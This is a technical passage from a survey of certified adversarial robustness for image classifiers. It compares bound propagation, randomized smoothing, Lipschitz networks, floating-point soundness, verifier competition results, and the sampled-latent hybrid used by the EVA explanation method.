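The two outputs are nearly equal, since $y_1 - y_2 = 0.2x_2$ stays within $[-0.2, 0.2]$. The reachable set is a thin ellipse along the diagonal. SDP-CROWN encloses it in a circle of radius $\sqrt2$, which allows $y_1 - y_2$ to range from $-2$ to $2$, ten times the true range. Adding the box around the ellipse does not help, because the point $(1, -1)$, where $y_1 - y_2 = 2$, lies inside both the circle and the box.

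The new method keeps the ellipse, described as the image of the input ball under the layer's weights. This description adds no error at the first layer, and at later layers the only error comes from the earlier sets. The method also lets the slopes of the linear bounds vary freely, whereas SDP-CROWN takes them from α-CROWN.

Treating the ellipse exactly would require a multiplier at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that combines the weights of the whole layer. Chiu and colleagues use a simpler condition, which bounds the eigenvalues by the largest sum of absolute values in any row. They scale the rows and tune the scales together with the slopes. In a convolutional layer, two inputs interact only if they share a filter window, so most entries of the matrix are zero and a GPU can compute the row sums quickly.

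The next table covers five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that were not specially trained to limit their Lipschitz constants. The best earlier result is the highest among SDP-CROWN, α-CROWN, β-CROWN and BICCOS. Methods that use branch and bound had a time limit of 150 seconds per image.

| Network | $\ell_2$ radius | Best earlier result | New bounds alone | With branch and bound | Accuracy under PGD |
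|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-small, ordinary training | 0.15 | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| MNIST, CNN-small, adversarial training | 0.25 | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small, ordinary training | 8/255 | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 13.5% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% | 53% |

Even without splitting, the new bounds outperform older verifiers that use branch and bound. They took 4 to 25 seconds per image on average, or 7 to 49 seconds when combined with branch and bound. The remaining gap between verified accuracy and accuracy under attack is two percentage points for the adversarially trained MNIST network and 11 to 14.5 points on CIFAR-10.

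Chiu and colleagues did not test their method on ImageNet. On these five networks, they applied the new constraint only to the first layer, where it should scale well. In VGG-16, each input value shares a filter window with at most 75 values, including itself, so the constraint's matrix would take about 45 MB. The other layers would still need the much larger coefficient matrices of ordinary backward mode, and the bounds would still be loose because VGG-16 is deep.

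### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids bounding the network's layers altogether. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier $f$ into a new one, $g$, which returns the class that $f$ chooses most often when the image contains random noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\bigl(f(x + \eta) = c\bigr), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

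The noise added to each input value is independent and Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$. A small change to $x$ shifts the distribution of noisy images slightly, and the overlap between the old and new distributions limits how much each class's share of the votes can change.

To find the exact limit, suppose the winning class receives a share $p > 1/2$ of the votes. The noisy images that $f$ assigns to this class form a region of input space with probability $p$. An attacker shifts the cloud by a vector $\delta$, and we want to know how far the region's probability could fall. The worst region, according to a classical result in statistics called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, is a half-space on the side away from the shift. Its probability after the shift is

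$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half, so that the class keeps its majority, as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The formula makes no assumptions about $f$'s architecture, depth or number of weights. This is why the method reaches ImageNet so easily.

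Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues use the following procedure.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and pick the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit $\underline p$ for its true share of the votes, which may be wrong with probability at most 0.001.
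4. If $\underline p > 1/2$, return the class with the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)$. Otherwise abstain.

Suppose 99,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for the same class and $\sigma = 0.25$. The lower limit is about 0.989, which gives a radius of about 0.57. If all 100,000 agree, the limit is still slightly below 1, and the radius is about $3.8\sigma$, or 0.95. Larger radii therefore need many more samples or stronger noise, and stronger noise makes images harder to classify.

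Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet images and certified 500 test images. The following table gives the best noise level they found for each radius. The last column converts the radius for an image with 150,528 input values.

| $\ell_2$ radius | $\sigma$ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without perturbation | Largest $\ell_\infty$ ball inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 0.33/255 |
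| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% | 2.0/255 |

Certifying one image took about 110 seconds on a single GPU. The failure probability of 0.1% applies to each image separately, so the expected number of false certificates across 500 certified images could be as high as 0.5. Claiming with 99.9% confidence that all 500 are valid would require a failure probability of 0.0002% per image. With the same number of samples, this would lower the maximum radius only slightly, from about $3.8\sigma$ to $3.65\sigma$.

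Later work improved the results mainly by removing the noise before classification. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put a pretrained diffusion model, which removes noise from images, in front of a pretrained classifier. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 without further training. *DiffSmooth* (2023), which also uses a diffusion model, raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 to 53%.

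All these certificates apply to $g$, the classifier that takes the vote, and not to a single run of $f$. A deployed system that relies on them must therefore classify many noisy copies of each image. Prediction needs fewer copies than certification, but the predicted class has some probability of differing from $g$'s.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its outputs never move more than $L$ times as far as its inputs:

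$$\|z(x) - z(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2 \qquad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

A margin is the difference between two scores, so it can change by at most $\sqrt2\,L$ times the size of the perturbation. If the smallest margin on the original image is $m$, the prediction is certified for every $\ell_2$ perturbation smaller than

$$R = \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

Once $L$ is known, computing a certificate takes one forward pass through the network. For example, with $L = 1$ and a smallest margin of 0.5, the radius is about 0.35. The result is deterministic and needs no samples.

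It is difficult to find a small enough Lipschitz constant $L$. For an affine layer, the constant is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases distances, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is a valid constant for the whole network. This product is usually enormous in an ordinary network because it is calculated as if every layer stretched the same perturbation as much as possible.

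In Chiu and colleagues' comparison, this simple calculation certified 0% of images on all five networks in the table above. On nine other MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, whose training had limited their Lipschitz constants, it certified 29% to 77.5% of images, took at most 1.2 seconds per image, and beat α-CROWN on all nine. Like interval bounds, the calculation needs a network trained to suit it.

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, extended the approach to full-size images by changing the residual block. An ordinary residual block computes $x + F(x)$, and the simple bound on its Lipschitz constant, 1 plus that of $F$, can be very loose. If $F(x) = -x/2$, for example, the block halves every distance, but the bound is 1.5. Their architecture, LiResNet, makes $F$ linear and applies the activation after the sum. The block before the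 activation is then a single linear map, whose spectral norm can be calculated directly. They also changed the training loss to penalise several rival classes at once, which matters more with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Their network reached 45.6% standard and 35.0% verified accuracy on ImageNet at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). Greater capacity and extra training data later raised verified accuracy at this radius to about 38%. *LipNeXt* (2026) extended the approach to networks with one to two billion parameters and reported gains of up to eight percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1.

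### How the guarantees compare

The methods differ in almost every respect that matters to someone who wants to use a certificate.

| | Bound propagation, α,β-CROWN | Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | Smoothing with a diffusion model, Carlini and colleagues | Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | $\ell_\infty$, on one pixel up to the whole image | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_2$ |
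| Radius | not in the benchmark's description | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Largest $\ell_\infty$ ball inside | varies by property | 0.33/255 | about 0.3/255 | 0.09/255 |
| Guarantee | deterministic | 0.1% failure probability per image | probabilistic | deterministic |
| Classifier | original VGG-16 | vote of a network trained on noisy images | vote of a pretrained classifier behind a denoiser | special architecture and training |
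| Result | 18 of 18 selected properties | 49% of test images | 71% of test images | 35% of test images |
| Cost per image | limit of 20 minutes per property on average | 100,100 passes | thousands of passes through both networks | one pass |

Changing each of $n$ input values by $\epsilon$ moves the input an $\ell_2$ distance of $\epsilon\sqrt n$, so an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $r$ contains an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $r/\sqrt n$. For $n = 150{,}528$, $\sqrt n$ is about 388. An $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 therefore covers changes of only up to 0.33/255 in every value at once. To contain the standard $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 1/255, an $\ell_2$ ball needs a radius of about 1.52.

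The conversion makes the $\ell_2$ results look weaker than they are, because the larger ball also contains many images outside the smaller one. At a radius of 0.5, one colour value can move by 0.5, about half its range, if all the others stay fixed, or 100 values can each move by 0.05, almost 13/255. Which ball is more useful depends on the changes one expects.

Smoothing still does well when its $\ell_2$ guarantees are converted to $\ell_\infty$. DiffSmooth certifies 53% of ImageNet images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.5, which guarantees robustness within an $\ell_\infty$ radius of roughly 0.9/255. The best networks trained for interval bounds on 64-by-64 images certify about 14% at 1/255. The comparison is imperfect because the image sizes, radii and classifiers all differ, and smoothing's certificates are probabilistic. Still, someone who can accept a small failure probability and thousands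 of network passes per image gets a much more accurate classifier with smoothing.

Changing the noise distribution is not enough to make smoothing certify large $\ell_\infty$ balls. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) showed in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for a broad class of noise distributions, the largest $\ell_\infty$ radius smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the input dimension. The factor of 388 therefore reflects a limit of smoothing as well as the geometry of the two balls.

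### Exact proofs and rounded networks

Most certificates describe a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after almost every operation. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations. In float32, $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, so adding $2^{24}$, 1 and $-2^{24}$ from left to right gives 0. Adding $2^{24}$ and $-2^{24}$ first gives 1. GPUs and software libraries may use different orders for the same layer.

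A standard error bound shows how much this could matter. If a neuron adds $n$ products $w_i x_i$ in any order, and nothing overflows or underflows, the rounding error is at most

$$\frac{nu}{1 - nu}\sum_i |w_i x_i|,$$

where $u$ is $2^{-24}$ for float32. VGG-16's first fully connected layer has 25,088 inputs, so the factor is about 0.0015. If the absolute values of the products add up to 100, the result could in principle be off by 0.15. Typical errors are far smaller because many of them cancel, but a proof can't rely on that. In float64 the same factor is below $3 \times 10^{-12}$.

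Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to find counterexamples to verified robustness. They looked for images that a complete verifier certified with a worst-case margin of almost zero, then searched nearby for perturbed images that the network misclassified in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. They found such images for pretrained networks, although the verifier had certified that none existed. They also designed a network for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

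A verifier that rounds carefully can correctly bound a network's exact, real-valued output and still fail to bound the output that the deployed network computes. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call the first guarantee theoretical soundness and the second practical soundness. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to networks they built to detect features of their environment, such as the order or precision of additions, and change their behaviour accordingly. A sum like the one above can serve as the detector, since it returns 0 on one machine and 1 on another.

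These networks were designed to deceive, and Jia and Rinard chose images close to the limit. Rounding is unlikely to invalidate the certificate of an honestly trained network with a large worst-case margin. But a proof in real arithmetic is weak evidence if the network comes from someone with a reason to deceive.

Sound rounding adds computation to bound propagation because a verifier has to round each lower limit down and each upper limit up, which takes at least two multiplications where ordinary code uses one. GPUPoly does this on a GPU, while PyRAT offers floating-point soundness only on a CPU. To cover a deployed network too, a verifier could widen every interval by the error bound above, but the widening grows through the later layers like any other imprecision. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes substantially more computation.

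Randomized smoothing has the same weakness, but fixing it takes less computation. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2023) constructed an example with a certified radius of 1.26 and a counterexample at a distance of 0.8. Their corrected procedure runs at essentially the same speed and matched the usual certificates on the standard classifiers they tested. Lipschitz networks also need care, because power iteration, the usual way to calculate a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is slightly too small.

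### Testing the verifiers

Verifiers also contain ordinary software bugs. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result.

| Tool | Incorrect results |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, which are less serious because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. Agate's developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. SobolBox reports a property as proved when the output range it finds by sampling and optimisation contains no violation. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". It reported 204 properties as proved this way. Its two incorrect results were both on the cGAN benchmark, where it found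 10 of the 12 known counterexamples and probably reported the other two properties as proved.

A verifier's errors are hard to detect when nobody knows the right answer. SoundnessBench therefore contains properties with planted counterexamples that attacks such as PGD rarely find. A verifier that reports one of these properties as proved has made a mistake. The 2026 version has two small image networks and 60 properties.

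| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

SuperSimple, a baseline that runs PGD and then CROWN and α-CROWN, found none of the planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45, but it missed first place on this benchmark because of its one incorrect result.

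A second test, SAT ReLU, translates 3-SAT formulas into networks in the same way as the NP-hardness proof. It has 100 formulas, half known to have a solution and half known to have none. CORA gave one incorrect result on this test, and all 14 of SuperSimple's incorrect results came from it. Vibecheck, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 formulas.

Vibecheck's developers wrote it with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, over two months. It finished second overall with no incorrect results, which is encouraging, though tests of this kind cannot show that the code has no errors.

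The competition also changed how it judges counterexamples. Earlier editions let inputs exceed their limits by a small tolerance. If a property limited a pixel to 0.5, for example, one tool could submit a counterexample at 0.50001 while another correctly proved that none existed within the limit, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its limits exactly, and a fixed version of standard software computes the output. If that output violates the property only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool still earns its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof.

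Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is a stronger safeguard that requires tools to produce a proof a separate program can check. A bug in the verifier alone would then not produce a false certificate, because the checker would reject the faulty proof. The checker would still have to be correct, and it would have to account for rounding for the proof to cover the deployed network.

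## What is gained and lost when sampled ranges in a latent layer replace the first part of the proof?

A sampled-latent hybrid passes random perturbations of an image through the first part of a network and records the smallest and largest value of each activation in an internal layer. It then propagates bounds only from that layer to the output. This avoids propagating bounds through the early layers, where linear bounds need the most memory on an ImageNet-sized network, but the result is no longer a proof. Fel and colleagues built such a hybrid for EVA (Explainability using Verified perturbation Analysis), a method that uses bounds to explain a classifier's decision.

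### How EVA ranks the regions of an image

EVA treats a region of the image as important if an attacker who cannot change that region does much worse. It measures the attacker's success by the adversarial overlap, the largest lead that any rival class can gain over the predicted class $c$ within the perturbation set $\mathcal B$:

$$\mathrm{AO}(x, \mathcal B) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal B,\; c' \ne c} \bigl[f_{c'}(x + \delta) - f_c(x + \delta)\bigr].$$

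$\mathrm{AO}(x, \mathcal B)$ is the worst margin with its sign reversed. Let $\mathcal B_u$ contain only the perturbations that leave region $u$ unchanged. The importance of $u$ is the drop from $\mathrm{AO}(x, \mathcal B)$ to $\mathrm{AO}(x, \mathcal B_u)$.

Suppose an image has two regions whose changes $a$ and $b$ lie in $[-1, 1]$, and the rival class's lead is $-2 + 3a + b$. When both regions can change, the lead can reach 2. Fixing the first region ($a = 0$) lowers the maximum to $-1$, so the class cannot change. Fixing the second ($b = 0$) lowers it to 1. The regions' importances are these reductions, 3 and 1.

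The exact overlap is usually too hard to compute, so EVA replaces it with an upper limit from bound propagation:

$$\overline{\mathrm{AO}}(x, \mathcal B) = \max_{c' \ne c} \overline f_{c'}(x, \mathcal B) - \underline f_c(x, \mathcal B),$$

$$\mathrm{EVA}(x, u, \mathcal B) = \overline{\mathrm{AO}}(x, \mathcal B) - \overline{\mathrm{AO}}(x, \mathcal B_u).$$

The first term is the same for every region. Fel and colleagues divide each image into a 12 by 12 grid, so an explanation takes 145 runs of the bounding method, one with the whole image free and one for each cell.

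A targeted version uses a single rival class. It computes the importances once with perturbations that only brighten pixels and once with perturbations that only darken them, then subtracts the second result from the first. For a handwritten four, this can indicate where adding or removing part of a line would do most to make the network classify it as a nine.

### What the original version guarantees

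The original version of EVA starts its bounds at the pixels, so both overlap limits are sound. If $\overline{\mathrm{AO}}(x, \mathcal B_u)$ is negative, keeping region $u$ unchanged guarantees the prediction, however the rest of the image changes within the allowed radius.

The importance itself has no such guarantee, because it is a difference between two upper limits. Suppose the exact overlaps are 2 and $-1$, so the true importance is 3. Sound limits of 5 and 4 give an importance of 1, while equally sound limits of 5 and 0 give an importance of 5. Attacks could supply the missing half of the argument. If an attack reaches a lead of $a$ with the whole image free and $a_u$ with the region fixed, then

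$$a - \overline{\mathrm{AO}}(x, \mathcal B_u) \;\le\; \mathrm{AO}(x, \mathcal B) - \mathrm{AO}(x, \mathcal B_u) \;\le\; \overline{\mathrm{AO}}(x, \mathcal B) - a_u.$$

EVA does not compute these limits, so its guarantee is that the bounds cover every perturbation, and it does not extend to the ranking.

Two features of the formula can also distort the ranking. First, EVA bounds the rival's score and the correct class's score separately, which loses the cancellation that merging the margin with the last layer would preserve. If a pixel raises both scores of a linear classifier by the same weight $w$, changing it cannot affect the decision, but EVA gives it an importance of $2\epsilon|w|$. Second, fixing one region at a time can miss regions that can substitute for each other. If the rival's lead is $-1 + 2\max(a, b)$, an attacker can change the class through either region. Fixing only one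 leaves the maximum lead at 1, so both get an importance of zero, even with exact overlaps.

Fel and colleagues prove that EVA ranks every pixel changed by the closest class-changing perturbation above every pixel it leaves alone, provided that this perturbation is unique and $\epsilon$ equals its size. However, the proof uses the exact overlap, not an upper bound on it. The result is also of little use for the $\ell_\infty$ ball, where the closest adversarial perturbation tends to change nearly every pixel. For a linear margin, for example, it changes every pixel with a nonzero weight.

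### Do tighter bounds give better explanations?

Four measures of explanation quality appear in the experiments:

- Deletion replaces pixels with random values, most important first, and records how the predicted class's probability falls. A lower average is better.
- Insertion starts from random values and restores the most important pixels first. A higher average is better.
- μFidelity is the correlation between the total importance of a random fifth of the image's variables and the fall in probability when random values replace them. Higher is better.
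- Robustness-S$_r$ lets PGD change only the most important pixels and measures how large a perturbation it needs. Lower is better.

Fel and colleagues compared several ways of computing the bounds for a fully connected MNIST network with four hidden layers. They measured tightness by the average of $\overline{\mathrm{AO}}(x, \mathcal B)$. The exact overlap does not depend on the method, so a lower average means tighter bounds.

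| Bounds | Tightness | Deletion | Insertion | μFidelity | Robustness-S$_r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 4.58 | .148 | .588 | .222 | .077 |
| Forward mode | 2.66 | .150 | .580 | .209 | .078 |
| Backward mode | 2.36 | .115 | .607 | .274 | .074 |
| All three combined | 1.55 | .089 | .736 | .428 | .069 |

The results of Fel and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that scores rise as bounds get tighter. The tightest bounds gave the best explanations on every measure, but forward mode did slightly worse than IBP on all four measures, although its bounds were much tighter, while backward mode did clearly better than forward mode with bounds only a little tighter. A likely reason is that an error common to all regions cancels in the subtraction, so loose bounds harm the ranking only when some regions' bounds are looser than others', which average tightness doesn't measure.

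These experiments used a radius of 0.5 and relied little on the certificates themselves. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every image's perturbation set at that radius contains the same uniformly grey picture, so no classifier can be robust on images of two different classes. The bounds are then useful only for comparing regions.

Fel and colleagues also tested a version that estimates both overlaps directly from random perturbations, to see how much the bounds contribute. The CIFAR-10 network has three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones.

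| Dataset and version | Deletion | Insertion | μFidelity | Robustness-S$_r$ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, bounds | .089 | .736 | .428 | .069 | 1.29 s |
| MNIST, samples only | .101 | .621 | .378 | .067 | 14.4 s |
| CIFAR-10, bounds | .164 | .290 | .352 | .025 | 12.7 s |
| CIFAR-10, samples only | .184 | .270 | .397 | .022 | 186.6 s |

Bounds did better on deletion and insertion, while samples did slightly better on robustness and, on CIFAR-10, had higher μFidelity. The clearest advantage of the bounds was that they were 11 to 15 times faster than sampling, but this requires networks small enough for linear bounds.

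### The hybrid for ImageNet

In their hybrid method for VGG-16, Fel and colleagues split the network $f$ into a first part $h$ and a second part $g$, so that $f(x) = g(h(x))$.

1. Draw $n$ perturbations $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ uniformly from the perturbation set and compute $h(x + \delta_i)$ for each.
2. Record the smallest and largest value of every latent activation $j$:

$$\hat l_j = \min_i h_j(x + \delta_i), \qquad \hat u_j = \max_i h_j(x + \delta_i).$$

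3. Treat the box $[\hat l, \hat u]$ as the input to $g$ and propagate bounds to the class scores.
4. Repeat these steps with each region of the image fixed, and subtract the resulting overlap from the one for the whole image.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this "sacrifices theoretical guarantees" and that the sampled ranges lie inside the true ones. Yet in the caption of their results table, they describe EVA as the only method guaranteed to search the whole perturbation set. This is true of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results but not of the ImageNet results in the same table. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which also presents EVA, repeats the warning that the verified analysis is not always suited to ImageNet models.

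### Why the result bounds nothing

The sampled box is too small because random perturbations almost never reach an activation's true extremes. But like any IBP box, it can also contain combinations of activations that no image produces.

Both errors can occur at once in the earlier example, where $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$, $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and both inputs lie in $[-1, 1]$. The true range of each activation is $[-2, 2]$, and 1,000 random samples give about $[-1.92, 1.92]$ on average.

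- Suppose the rival's score is $y_1$ and the correct class has a fixed score of 1.95. The hybrid limits the rival to 1.92, so the prediction seems safe, but the input $(1, 1)$ gives the rival a score of 2.
- Suppose the rival's score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y_2)$. Its true maximum is 2, but the hybrid allows 3.84, much as IBP allowed 4.

The hybrid's overlap is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true overlap, so a negative value does not prove robustness and a positive value is not a counterexample. Sound propagation after the latent layer doesn't fix this, because its guarantee covers only the sampled box.

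The subtraction can also give a region negative importance, which would mean that the attacker does better with fewer pixels to change. Fixing a region can never increase the exact overlap or the IBP bound on it. But the hybrid draws two finite samples, so an activation's sampled range may happen to be wider when the region is fixed.

### How far random samples reach

The error is small for two inputs but enormous for an ImageNet picture. Consider a latent activation that adds up the changes in all 150,528 input values with equal weights. An attacker can move every value by $\epsilon$ in the same direction, so the activation can rise by $150{,}528\,\epsilon$. In a random perturbation, most of the changes cancel. Each has a standard deviation of $\epsilon/\sqrt3$, so their sum has a standard deviation of

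$$\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{150{,}528}{3}} = 224\,\epsilon.$$

The largest of 1,000 normally distributed values lies on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The sampled maximum is therefore about $726\,\epsilon$, or 0.48% of the true maximum. An attacker could leave the sampled range by moving every input value in the right direction by slightly more than 0.5% of $\epsilon$.

Taking more samples barely changes this. A million would reach about 0.7% of the true maximum, and a billion about 0.9%. Getting a single sample above 10% would take more than $10^{980}$ samples on average.

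Not every activation depends equally on the whole image. If its weights form the vector $w$, the share of the true half-range that 1,000 samples reach is roughly

$$3.24\;\frac{\|w\|_2}{\sqrt3\,\|w\|_1},$$

provided that no few weights dominate. The share depends mainly on how many input values matter.

| Input values with equal weight | Share of the true half-range reached by 1,000 samples |
|---|---|
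| 1 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 1.9% |
| 150,528 | 0.48% |

Sampling therefore works best in the early layers, where each neuron depends on a small window of the image. The hybrid instead uses it in the fully connected layers, where every neuron can depend on the whole image.

Samples do support a different, probabilistic statement. If an activation has a continuous distribution, a fresh random perturbation is equally likely to rank anywhere among the $n + 1$ values. The probability that it is the new smallest or largest value is

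$$\frac{2}{n + 1},$$

which is 0.2% for 1,000 samples. This is true whatever the network computes. But it applies to one activation at a time, and with 4,096 activations a fresh perturbation would leave the sampled range of about eight on average. Guaranteeing a 99% chance that a new perturbation stays inside all 4,096 ranges by simply adding up these probabilities would take about 820,000 samples. Even then, the statement would say nothing about an attacker, who does not choose perturbations at random.

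Sampled ranges can also rank regions in the wrong order. Suppose region A contains one pixel value with a weight of 10, and region B contains 100 pixel values with a weight of 0.5 each. Fixing A lowers the activation's true maximum by $10\,\epsilon$ and fixing B lowers it by $50\,\epsilon$, so B is five times as important to an attacker. But the width of a sampled range depends on the sum of the squared weights, to which A contributes 100 and B contributes 25. In a large image, sampling makes A appear about four times as important as B.

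Sampling noise can also hide the small effect of fixing one cell. If all 144 cells matter equally, fixing one narrows the sampled range of an activation by about 0.35%. With 1,000 samples per run, the ranges from two independent runs typically differ by about 11%, some 30 times as much. Averaging over 4,096 independent activations would reduce this variation to about 0.17%, still half as large as the effect. Reusing the same random perturbations in both runs would remove much of the noise.

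Fel and colleagues do not give the number of samples, but their timings allow a rough estimate. RISE, a method that explains a classifier by hiding random parts of the image, made 6,000 passes per explanation and took 1,215 seconds for 100 explanations. The hybrid took 6,454 seconds for 100 explanations, each of which needed 145 sampled boxes. At RISE's speed, that is enough time for about 220 samples per box. That many samples would reach about 0.4% of the true half-range in the example with equal weights.

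### What is left to verify after the penultimate layer

Fel and colleagues cut VGG-16 at its penultimate layer, which has 4,096 neurons. Although they do not discuss it, this leaves only one affine layer for bound propagation, with about 3% of VGG-16's weights, plus one set of ReLUs if the cut comes before the activation. In either case, IBP gives the exact range of each class score over the sampled box, so linear bounds could not improve on it.

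The verified part of the calculation therefore reduces to a formula. Let $\mu$ and $r$ be the centre and radius of the box after any remaining ReLUs, and let $w_c$ and $b_c$ be the last layer's weights and constant for class $c$. The overlap is

$$\max_{c' \ne c}\Bigl[(w_{c'} - w_c)^{\mathsf T}\mu + \bigl(|w_{c'}| + |w_c|\bigr)^{\mathsf T} r + b_{c'} - b_c\Bigr].$$

The hybrid is in effect a sampling method that combines its samples pessimistically. It allows all 4,096 activations to reach the worst end of their sampled ranges at once, and allows the same activation to take different values in the two class scores.

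This pessimism may be useful. Suppose each of the 4,096 activations adds up the changes in all 150,528 input values with random plus and minus signs, and a class score adds up the activations, again with random signs. An attacker can raise that score by at most about $51 \cdot 150{,}528\,\epsilon$. The next table compares the expected estimates with this true maximum, assuming 1,000 samples.

| Method | Estimate as a share of the true maximum |
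|---|---|
| Sample the class score directly | 0.6% |
| Sample the latent ranges, then bound the last layer | 39% |
| Use the exact latent ranges, then bound the last layer | 8,000% |

The hybrid gets much closer than either alternative because its two errors partly cancel, but nothing ensures that they will. With 100,000 activations instead of 4,096, the same calculation gives 190%, so the hybrid would overestimate the attacker. Real activations are neither linear nor random, and the balance between the errors could differ between images.

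### How the hybrid did on ImageNet

The next table compares the hybrid with some of the other methods that Fel and colleagues tested on VGG-16. Saliency and SmoothGrad use gradients with respect to the pixels, while Grad-CAM++ uses gradients and activations in the last convolutional layer. Greedy-AS uses PGD attacks to build a set of important pixels, and Greedy-AO does the same with adversarial overlap as its criterion. Times are for 100 explanations.

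| Method | Deletion | Insertion | μFidelity | Robustness-S$_r$ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | .057 | .126 | .035 | .769 | 0.36 s |
| SmoothGrad | .051 | .069 | .019 | .809 | 9.63 s |
| Grad-CAM++ | .074 | .285 | .054 | .800 | 0.19 s |
| RISE | .074 | .276 | .154 | .818 | 1,215 s |
| Greedy-AS | .088 | .047 | .023 | .612 | 180,056 s |
| Greedy-AO | .086 | .050 | .023 | .752 | 26,762 s |
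| EVA, hybrid | .070 | .289 | .048 | .758 | 6,454 s |

The hybrid had the best insertion score, but only by .004 over Grad-CAM++, which is about 34,000 times faster. Four gradient methods did better on deletion. On μFidelity, the hybrid's score of .048 was third, behind RISE at .154 and Grad-CAM++ at .054, although the text ranks EVA second. On robustness, it came second in the main comparison, or third if Greedy-AO is included. The best evidence for the hybrid is that no other method scored this consistently across all four measures.

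It was also about 28 times faster than Greedy-AS. One copy of the preprint lists 18,005 seconds for Greedy-AS in its main table, which would make it only about three times faster. The published version lists 180,056 seconds in both tables, so the smaller figure is probably missing its last digit.

The comparison does not show whether bounding the last layer helped. Fel and colleagues tested the samples-only version on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but give no separate result for it on ImageNet, so the scores there could come entirely from the sampling and the grid. Running IBP through all of VGG-16 would have been another useful comparison. It would keep the guarantee, and by the earlier estimate of 3 milliseconds per run, 145 runs would take less than half a second. The bounds would be extremely loose, but the ranking might still contain some information.

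The size of the perturbation is also unclear, because the ImageNet experiments used $\epsilon = 5$ without stating the pixel scale. The usual Keras version of VGG-16 takes pixel values from 0 to 255, which would make the radius 5/255 of the range. On a scale of 0 to 1, a radius of 5 would be five times the whole range. The 0 to 255 scale is much more plausible, but the random replacement values in the deletion test lie between 0 and 1, which fits the smaller scale better.

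These results make the hybrid a reasonable heuristic for drawing heat maps. Fel and colleagues also judged its maps more localised than RISE's and less noisy than those from gradient methods. A heat map can be informative without a proof, and users can check it by deleting or restoring pixels. Proving that certain pixels guarantee the decision requires a different method.

### Explanations that keep the proof

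A robust explanation is a set of input features with that guarantee. If those features stay fixed, no change of up to $\epsilon$ in the others alters the prediction. In EVA's notation, a region $u$ is a robust explanation if $\overline{\mathrm{AO}}(x, \mathcal B_u)$ is negative and the bounds are sound. The set of all pixels always qualifies, so the aim is to find a small set. An explanation is optimal if removing any feature would make it lose robustness.

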